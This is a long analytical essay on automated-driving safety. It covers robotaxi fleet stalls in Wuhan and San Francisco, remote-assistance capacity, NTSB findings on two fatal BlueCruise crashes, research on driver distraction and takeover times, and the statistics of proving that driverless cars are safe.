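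The fallback won't work if the first fault also cuts power to the brakes and steering. Like a second sensing channel, it needs its own computer and power supply, and it also needs a second way to brake and steer. A car stuck in traffic still uses power to run its sensors and computer, so it should head for a parking place while it has enough charge to reach one. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes Waymos that ran out of battery in traffic.

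### When stopping is itself dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane creates the same hazard as the stationary cars in the earlier examples, because everyone behind has to notice it in time. Stopping on the shoulder is risky too. A human driver whose truck breaks down puts out warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that American regulators now let such trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. Stopping is also a bad choice on a level crossing, in a tunnel filling with smoke or across the doors of a fire station. But moving can be worse than stopping, as when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

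On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to a police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway.

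Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that a communication fault or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in every car. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, but that remains unconfirmed. Neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

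If the commentary is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping after losing a connection may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is a poor rule for 100 cars on main roads. Safety standards should require a car to manage with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. A draft of China's mandatory standard, completed in June, would do so, according to ifeng.

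### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is much better documented. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But in some cases a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

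According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities regulator in January, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to move it in the rest.

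The 96 percent figure offers limited reassurance, because a car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes before driving off counts the same as one that waits for two. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. However, the 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary congestion.

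*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's own account. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Public transport vehicles got stuck behind Waymos in seven incidents, once for 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended the service, because refusing new passengers doesn't clear the cars already on the street. The agency concedes it can't cleanly separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the power cut, and its staff were too busy that evening to record every incident.

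Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was the safeguard for stuck cars, but at the hearing Waymo attributed its slowness to the same surge in requests that had delayed the cars. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

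### Bad management or bad design?

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who wrote with Widen, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal regulation of remote operations, with backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

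Smith says Waymo may have handled its queue badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage.

Suspending earlier would surely have helped, as Koopman says, but the phrase "management failure" understates the design's role. The backlog blocked streets only because a car that got no answer stayed where it was. A human driver who is unsure at a dark signal can edge forward when the others have stopped, or turn off and park. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days. They caused little trouble when the fleet was small, and the company kept them as it grew.

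### Ten assistants and 800 cars

A service that answers cars' requests for help can work for months and then collapse in minutes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten assistants who each answer 120 requests an hour can handle 1,200 in total. A fleet of 800 cars, each asking once every two hours on average, sends 400 an hour, so the assistants are busy a third of the time. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, the hourly total will rarely differ from 400 by more than about 60, so the service looks overstaffed.

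Then the lights go out, and each car requests help ten times an hour. Requests now arrive at 8,000 an hour, and the backlog starts to grow by 6,800 an hour. The growth slows because a waiting car doesn't send another request. After six minutes, about 430 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 680, leaving only 120 cars moving at any moment, and the average wait is 34 minutes.

Doubling the staff to 20 still leaves 560 cars waiting 14 minutes each. To keep up, the company needs either about 67 assistants or a drop in requests from ten an hour per car to fewer than 1.5. Demand for help peaks when requests share a cause, so staffing for an average hour, even with a generous margin, may be far too low.

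The Voice of San Francisco reported from the March hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage, or about 36 per assistant if all the assistants worked at once. The company declined to give the actual ratio.

A better design has the car ask for help while it is still approaching the junction and sets a time limit for the answer. If no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds, the car does something it can do alone. Some requests are unnecessary because the car could cross safely by itself, and these should be removed. When the car cannot tell whether crossing is safe, it should turn onto another road or pull over before the junction, which takes more time but keeps the junction clear. Parking spaces may run out in a long emergency, so the company also has to start withdrawing cars early.

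### Did the phone network fail?

Reporters and experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) states that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, and quotes experts who thought this had cut the cars off. Smith considered the same explanation but called it speculation. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted in HITS 96.5's *Massive San Francisco power outage stalls Waymo robotaxis across city*, noted that such cars are designed to cope when they lose communication.

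In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. The surge of requests in its queue suggests that many cars could still reach the company. Some may also have had a poor connection, but there is no public evidence of how many.

The next emergency could easily disable the mobile network. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* reports that during the 2025 Iberian blackout, demand on Portugal's mobile networks spiked just as operators were switching off 5G equipment to save backup power. Subscribing to two networks may not help much. Mission Local (2026) reported that in March 2026 San Francisco's emergency department received preliminary reports that customers of several mobile companies couldn't reach 911, or reached it only after long delays. During such an outage, a car that waits for permission would be stuck until the network recovered, however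 many assistants were on duty.

### What Waymo's remedy leaves out

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. In the queue example, this helps more than hiring ten extra people. But the mark presumably has to reach the cars over a network, so a car that never receives it still needs a safe way to handle a dark signal.

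Waymo promised that the change would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Police officers had to direct traffic by hand during the outage, so this is an improvement only if the cars also notice an officer standing in the junction. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they struggled at junctions that people were controlling. The remote assistant was useful for a car that can't follow an officer's signals.

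The remedy also applies only to power cuts. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that a storm on 18 November flooded streets in San Francisco and left at least five Waymos stranded. Remote staff took half an hour to get one of them, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company had paused its service before the next storm. That was sensible, and it is the easiest precaution when there is a forecast. An earthquake comes with almost no warning, so the cars have to handle the first hour on their own.

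### Maps, satellites and radio signals

The same analysis applies to everything else a driverless car uses from outside. Each of these things can improve normal driving, but the car should be able to slow down, pull over or stop without any of them.

A stored map shows where the lanes run and which signal controls which lane, even when a truck hides them. It needs no connection once loaded, but roadworks can make it wrong overnight, and every car with that map then has the same error. A map can safely make a car more careful, for example by warning of a junction beyond a bend, but it should never override cones that the sensors detect.

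Satellite positioning can be several metres off among tall buildings, which is more than the width of a lane, and tunnels or jammers block it. A car can then estimate its movement from its wheels and motion sensors for a while. If its heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts about 0.65 metres sideways during a 75-metre stop, which is within the roughly 0.9 metres a typical car has to spare on each side of a motorway lane. Over a gentle stop of 225 metres, it would drift 2 metres, into the next lane. The fallback therefore needs cameras or lidar to follow the lane, unless it is a short, hard stop. Some systems also set their sensors' clocks by satellite, and these need an onboard clock that stays accurate without the signal.

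Traffic lights can broadcast when they will change, and cars can warn those behind them of fog or a crash before any sensor could detect it. But a blacked-out traffic light may stop transmitting too, and a broken-down car with a flat battery sends nothing, so the car must never treat the lack of a message as evidence that the road is clear.

Outside information should never make a car less cautious, but there should be a limit to how much caution it can add, because too much caution caused the trouble in San Francisco. If one false message can halt every car in its lane, the message system is itself a danger. A warning from outside should be able to slow a car or reroute it, but the car should use its own sensors to choose where to stop.

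### One software version in every car

Unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a fault in a robotaxi's software is in every car that runs that version, though the company can also correct all of them quickly. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 for entering closed ramps and construction zones on motorways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The second correction didn't prevent three Waymos from later entering the same closure on a motorway south of San Francisco, and in November California barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's motorways. Waymo then paused motorway driving in its other markets.

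Safety figures per car may not show the risk of many cars getting stuck at once. Suppose each of 800 cars gets stuck once in 1,000 hours. If they get stuck separately, recovery crews have an average of 0.8 cars an hour to collect. If one defect stops all 800 together once in 1,000 hours, the rate per car is the same, but crews who clear 20 cars an hour need 40 hours to collect them all.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a tenth of the fleet first. This doesn't help with a weakness that the old and new versions share, such as waiting for an answer. San Francisco therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. The plans should cover how to move a stopped car when nobody at the company answers the phone. At present, firefighters try hand signals, then speak to the company through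 the car's outside microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. Firefighters should be able to drive the car without the company's permission, and a car with no steering wheel needs some other control that they can use on the spot.

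## Decide what a supervising driver can be relied on to catch

When a partially automated car travelling at motorway speed fails to detect a stopped vehicle, the driver may be the only safeguard left. A manufacturer that relies on the driver needs evidence that drivers catch dangerous errors, just as it would need evidence that a second sensor catches them.

### Why watching is harder than driving

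In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask the same people to check that the machine does it properly and to take over when it can't. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

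People who only watch also lose track of the situation. A driver who has been steering for ten minutes knows that there is a van in the next lane and that the road feels slippery, but one who has been supervising may have to work that out after the trouble starts. Skills also fade without practice, and people usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

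For drivers, the evidence that automation reduces attention is much stronger than the evidence that it erodes skill. Most users of partial automation still do a good deal of driving themselves. That may change with systems that handle whole trips, and people who learn to drive with one may never become very skilled.

A better model can make a car more dangerous if the driver's attention falls far enough. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 10 hours, and an alert driver misses only one in 10,000 of them, so an error goes uncaught once every 100,000 hours. An improved version makes a dangerous error only once every 1,000 hours, but the driver has relaxed and misses one in 50. An error now goes uncaught once every 50,000 hours, twice as often as before.

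These numbers are invented, but research supports both assumptions behind them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but can't make rules, reviewed some of it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In one laboratory study, people watched very short clips of driving, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. On real roads, drivers using one manufacturer's system did considerably more eating, phoning and the like with a newer version, which steered for longer without a break, than with the older one.

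### Five seconds in San Antonio

The NTSB report covers the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024. At 9:48 pm on 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the lane ahead. Investigators did not determine why, though its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication.

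The road was straight, dry and lit, and some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Neither he nor the Ford braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died.

Ford's driver monitoring system, a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head, recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

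| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The car covered about 134 metres during the four seconds he spent glancing at the screen. Each glance lasted less than two seconds, the longest that federal design guidelines recommend. The glances were dangerous because he looked at the road so little in between.

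The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It alerts a driver who looks away for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. A driver could watch the road only 4 percent of the time and never get an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing back for 0.2.

He got two alerts for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The Honda was about 270 metres away at the second alert. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to start braking, and then brakes hard, needs about 170 metres to stop from that speed. He must have looked up, because the alert ended, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds.

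The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation, and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. But Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, to limit false braking, since the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars. The automatic emergency brake has no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to detect a hazard with enough certainty to brake in these conditions.

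That left the driver as the only dependable safeguard, and Ford's owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity as a factor because he had bought the car new and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. That seems hasty, since he had probably never met this situation before and those miles can have taught him little about it. They would have taught him much more about how well the car usually drives. His attention wasn't independent of the automation, because the same smooth driving that hid the gap in the software had given him reason to look away.

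### A phone on the steering wheel in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Ford was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. The monitoring camera recorded her looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. A picture it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

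Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone. Each time he did, the system classified him as looking at the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see anything between the wheel and the windscreen. The driver was probably using a phone, but nobody could examine it to confirm this.

Even a perfect eye tracker would have been of limited use here, because a drunk driver can stare at a stopped car and not react. Ford's system does not check for impairment. Sober drivers have a milder version of the problem. The NTSB cites research in which drivers who saw a hazard failed to act because they expected the car to deal with it.

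The car's speed left little room to stop. The road curves, and a driver can see about 160 metres ahead. Someone with a typical reaction time needs nearly all of that to stop from 72 mph, compared with about 84 metres from 45 mph. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have hidden them for part of the approach, so even a sober, watchful driver might have hit them at 72 mph. The car's record shows a stationary vehicle ahead only in the last 0.4 seconds.

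### The settings Ford allowed, and its reply

The NTSB criticised several choices that Ford left to drivers. Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. They could also leave off the function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, or set it up to 20 mph above the limit. Hands-free driving stayed available in work zones, and the mode that requires hands on the wheel worked at up to 113 mph.

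Emergency braking was on in both crashes and did nothing, so locking it on would not have helped. The speed function was probably off in Philadelphia, because the car was going faster than the function's highest setting allows. At that setting, the car would have approached at 65 mph and needed about 140 metres to stop, only about 20 metres less than the 160 metres of visible road.

A Ford spokesperson told CNN that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The statement is accurate, but it covers only malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, a monitoring timer that restarts after 0.2 seconds is a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

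NTSB investigators also gave Ford some credit for limiting BlueCruise's hands-free driving to mapped motorways and for monitoring drivers with a camera, which works better than a sensor that only measures force on the steering wheel. In the 37 minutes that Tesla's Autopilot was on before an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, its steering sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

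The agency wants monitoring systems to add up short glances, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alert drivers sooner. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already asks for much of this in cars that seek its top rating. The car must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within a thirty-second period. The count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

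Under those rules, the second San Antonio alert would have come at least two seconds earlier, and the 0.4-second glances wouldn't have reset anything. The ten-second rule might not have helped. The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but its total includes a glance that was nearly over when those 30 seconds began. The records support a minimum of about 10 to 13 seconds, so the warning might have come too late. A determined driver can also defeat the European rule by looking away for almost ten seconds in short glances, watching the road for two, and starting again.

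### What a month of use does to attention

Two crashes can't show how common such behaviour is. To find out, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, ran two trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, reported in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 drivers around Boston each borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts marked every moment when they were handling a phone, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

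Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time that each group spent on those distractions.

| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
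| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the trial they were more distracted with it than without it. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of the time it drove with Pilot Assist.

The figures for groups A and B in the last two weeks are unreliable because they come from so little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in that period and group B for only about 36 minutes, so a few long spells of eating could change the result. Group C's figures are more reliable, since they come from nearly 26 hours of automated driving, but its drivers were significantly more distracted than in manual driving only in the first two weeks.

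Group C also differed from the other groups in several ways. Its members did more motorway driving, had the newest software, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to relax sooner. This explanation fits Bainbridge's argument, but the trial can't separate it from the others.

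Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. If they do so on easy stretches of road, or when they want to eat, researchers may blame the automation for distraction that would have happened anyway. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger project that should help to settle this, with recordings of over 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. The project compares periods when the system is on with periods when it is available but off, and examines whether drivers switch it on because they plan to do something else or are getting drowsy.

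*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using four sets of recordings of everyday driving. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the automation was on.

The second IIHS trial tested whether alerts help. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings in a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. In roughly half of those cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect it.

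Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent. The video showed that around the time of an alert, drivers were looking away more often, and had both hands off the wheel more often, than when they started. They had learned how to respond to the sensor to keep warnings from escalating, so a manufacturer that looked only at escalations would wrongly conclude that they were becoming more attentive.

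This is partly good news, because it shows that drivers respond readily to alerts. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, called escalating reminders very effective at changing behaviour. The difficulty is designing alerts that drivers can't easily satisfy without watching the road, since they can easily nudge the steering wheel while looking elsewhere.

### What an average takeover time leaves out

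Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) averaged the mean take-over times from 129 studies and reported 2.72 seconds. Those means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers' times vary even more.

A safeguard has to work for slow drivers as well as typical ones. If individual times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45, and have the long tail that reaction times usually have (a lognormal distribution), about 7 percent of drivers need more than 5 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the meta-analysis, that collisions are outliers in the distribution, and that participants knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert than drivers on an ordinary commute.

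Most of these experiments start timing when the car prompts the driver to take over. BlueCruise never prompted either driver to take over for the stopped cars, because it didn't react to them. When a model misses an obstacle, the driver first has to notice the error without a prompt, and how long that takes depends on where they are looking.

A short takeover time can also be a bad sign. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* found that drivers respond faster when the situation is more urgent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025), a review of this research, notes that drivers who have more time generally take longer and perform better. They can check their mirrors and choose between braking and changing lanes. A manufacturer could therefore shorten its average takeover time by warning drivers later, but this would make its cars more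 dangerous.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and selected 6,206 in which the driver took over and continued in lane or behind another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those 2,031 cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than it had in the five seconds before.

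Some of that is unavoidable. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and braking reduces the closing speed at a rate *b*, the time to collision changes at this rate:

d(TTC)/d*t* = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

The time to collision keeps falling until *b*, the rate at which the driver reduces the closing speed, exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. If a car is 40 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, a driver who reduces the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second will stop closing the gap when it is 15 metres. The time to collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds. Many of the 78.5 percent were probably competent takeovers like this one.

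The researchers separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40 percent of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over, so a slightly later response might have been useless.

The recordings come from cars running or connected to openpilot, an open-source driving system, and its users may be more enthusiastic and watchful than most drivers. The data also include only takeovers that happened. A driver who never looks up doesn't take over, so a case like San Antonio would be missing.

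### Errors drivers catch, and an override that killed

Drivers catch a great many errors. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested five partially automated cars in congested motorway traffic and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average. The driver had to intervene in 85 percent of these events, or roughly once every four miles. If ordinary drivers missed even one in a hundred of these interventions, each would miss one about every 400 miles, and minor crashes with these systems would be common.

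AAA's drivers were there to evaluate the cars, so they were probably paying more attention than most. But heavy traffic also helps to keep a driver attentive in a way that an empty motorway at night does not, because errors are frequent, speeds are low, and there is always another car close by to watch.

It is therefore reasonable to count on drivers to catch errors that are frequent and develop slowly, such as drifting towards a lane line, but not to notice that a car has failed to react to something rare at high speed. To deal with such failures, the manufacturer needs a second way to detect the obstacle, or a lower speed limit for the automation. Ford could cap hands-free driving at 65 mph, the speed above which the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. Some drivers would switch the automation off rather than hold up faster traffic, but they would then be controlling the car themselves.

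Professional supervisors have the same weakness. The reported crashes of Avride, a robotaxi developer under federal investigation, happened with trained operators aboard. Uber also had an operator in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. These crashes don't show how often trained operators fail, because crash reports leave out the errors that operators caught in time.

A driver's intervention can be fatal. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in the Katy area of Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026), the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The driver, who faces a manslaughter charge, told investigators that the car was in self-driving mode, which Tesla disputes.

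If the preliminary finding holds, the driver was controlling the speed, but it isn't clear why. Drivers of ordinary cars sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, and that may have happened here. Full throttle towards a house is almost certainly a mistake, and the software could limit the power when its cameras detect a house ahead. Drivers still need to be able to override the automation with the accelerator in other situations, for example when the car stops for no reason in front of a truck. A manufacturer that lists the driver as a safeguard should also treat the driver's possible errors as hazards.

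### What a driver should do

Some of these precautions rest on good evidence and others on a single crash.

Before setting off:

- Assume that the car won't brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, even if the manual mentions no such limit. Ford's didn't.
- Leave automatic emergency braking on, and set any speed assistance to the limit itself. At 45 mph, the driver in Philadelphia would have needed about half the distance to stop.
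- Enter the destination and any charging stops while parked. The driver in San Antonio was looking at directions to a charger.
- Don't drive after drinking because the car can steer. Partial automation needs a sober supervisor.
- Practise taking over on a quiet road. People who had already experienced a takeover in an experiment responded faster to the next one. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) has drafted training modules with the help of workshops and focus groups, but training has limits. The drivers in the Volvo trial had about 90 minutes of it, one to one, and many still became distracted.

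While the automation is on:

- Put the phone away. Holding a device or doing a visual task lengthens takeover times, and a monitoring camera may not notice either.
- Keep glances at the screen to about a second. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, drivers whose glances stayed under 1.1 seconds had no collisions, while those who looked away for more than 1.6 seconds had more. Then watch the road for at least two seconds, which is Euro NCAP's standard for resetting the count, though not an experimental result.
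- Brake if the car ahead swerves or the gap is closing quickly, without waiting to see what the automation does. In both BlueCruise crashes, another driver had just swerved around the stopped vehicle.
- Slow down or take over before a work zone or fog, and choose a speed that allows for the driver's reaction time, not the car's.
- After two attention alerts in quick succession, switch the automation off for a while or take a break. The evidence for this is one crash, in which the alerts came 21 seconds apart, but the precaution costs very little.

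After taking over:

- Keep driving manually until the road ahead is clear. By Wang and Zhou's estimate, about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. In the Tesla trial, drivers took their hands off the wheel sooner after each alert as the weeks went by.
- Make some trips entirely without automation. This follows from Bainbridge's argument about skill, and direct evidence for drivers is thin.
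- Report a crash or a dangerous error to the manufacturer and to NHTSA. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an online forum.

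## Gather enough evidence before relying on the system

A driverless car has no driver to catch its errors, even those that are frequent and develop slowly. So before the car carries passengers, its maker needs good evidence of how often it will hurt someone.

"Our cars have driven 50 million miles safely" is not enough. To make a useful claim, a company must give a rate of harm, such as serious-injury crashes per million miles, along with the operating limits and software version for which it measured that rate. It must also compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. How much lower than the human rate it must be depends on which risks society accepts. Whether the company has measured the rate at all can be settled mostly by counting crashes and miles.

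### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and deaths are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean run is about e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After a system has driven 100 million miles without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for American drivers.

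*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Fleets are much bigger now, and Waymo reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week, which would reach 275 million in about 16 months.

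If one person dies, the target rises to about 435 million miles, because the probability of at most one death, e^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*), falls to 5 percent when *rn* is 4.74. The company should choose its target before it starts counting. If it stops at 275 million miles when no one has died, and otherwise continues to 435 million and passes if there is no second death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

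The human rate has moved since 2013. It rose to 1.38 in 2021, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), and then fell. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the agency's latest figure as 1.02 for the first half of 2026. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the same six months at 1.12, because the National Safety Council, a non-profit group, uses a wider definition of a road death. The choice of state matters much more:

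| Human baseline | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no death (millions) | Miles needed with one death (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 | 435 |
| US, first half of 2026 (NHTSA) | 1.02 | 294 | 465 |
| US, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 | 424 |
| Arizona, first quarter of 2026 | 1.55 | 193 | 306 |
| Minnesota, first quarter of 2026 | 0.47 | 637 | 1,009 |

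A fleet that matched Arizona's drivers would be more than three times as deadly as Minnesota's drivers. The half-year figures also slightly understate how deadly human driving is, since American roads are usually deadlier from July to December. The rate for the whole of 2025 was 1.10.

All these baselines divide deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, which makes them too strict for a single fleet. When someone dies in a collision between a robotaxi and another car, the whole death counts against the fleet, but the baseline divides it by both vehicles' miles. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average (an invented figure), an ordinary driver would be involved in about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate with about 183 million miles without a death.

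Showing that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate must drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving that it is safer. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. A larger improvement is easier to prove. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate has a 74 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, while one that is only 20 percent safer has a 9 percent chance.

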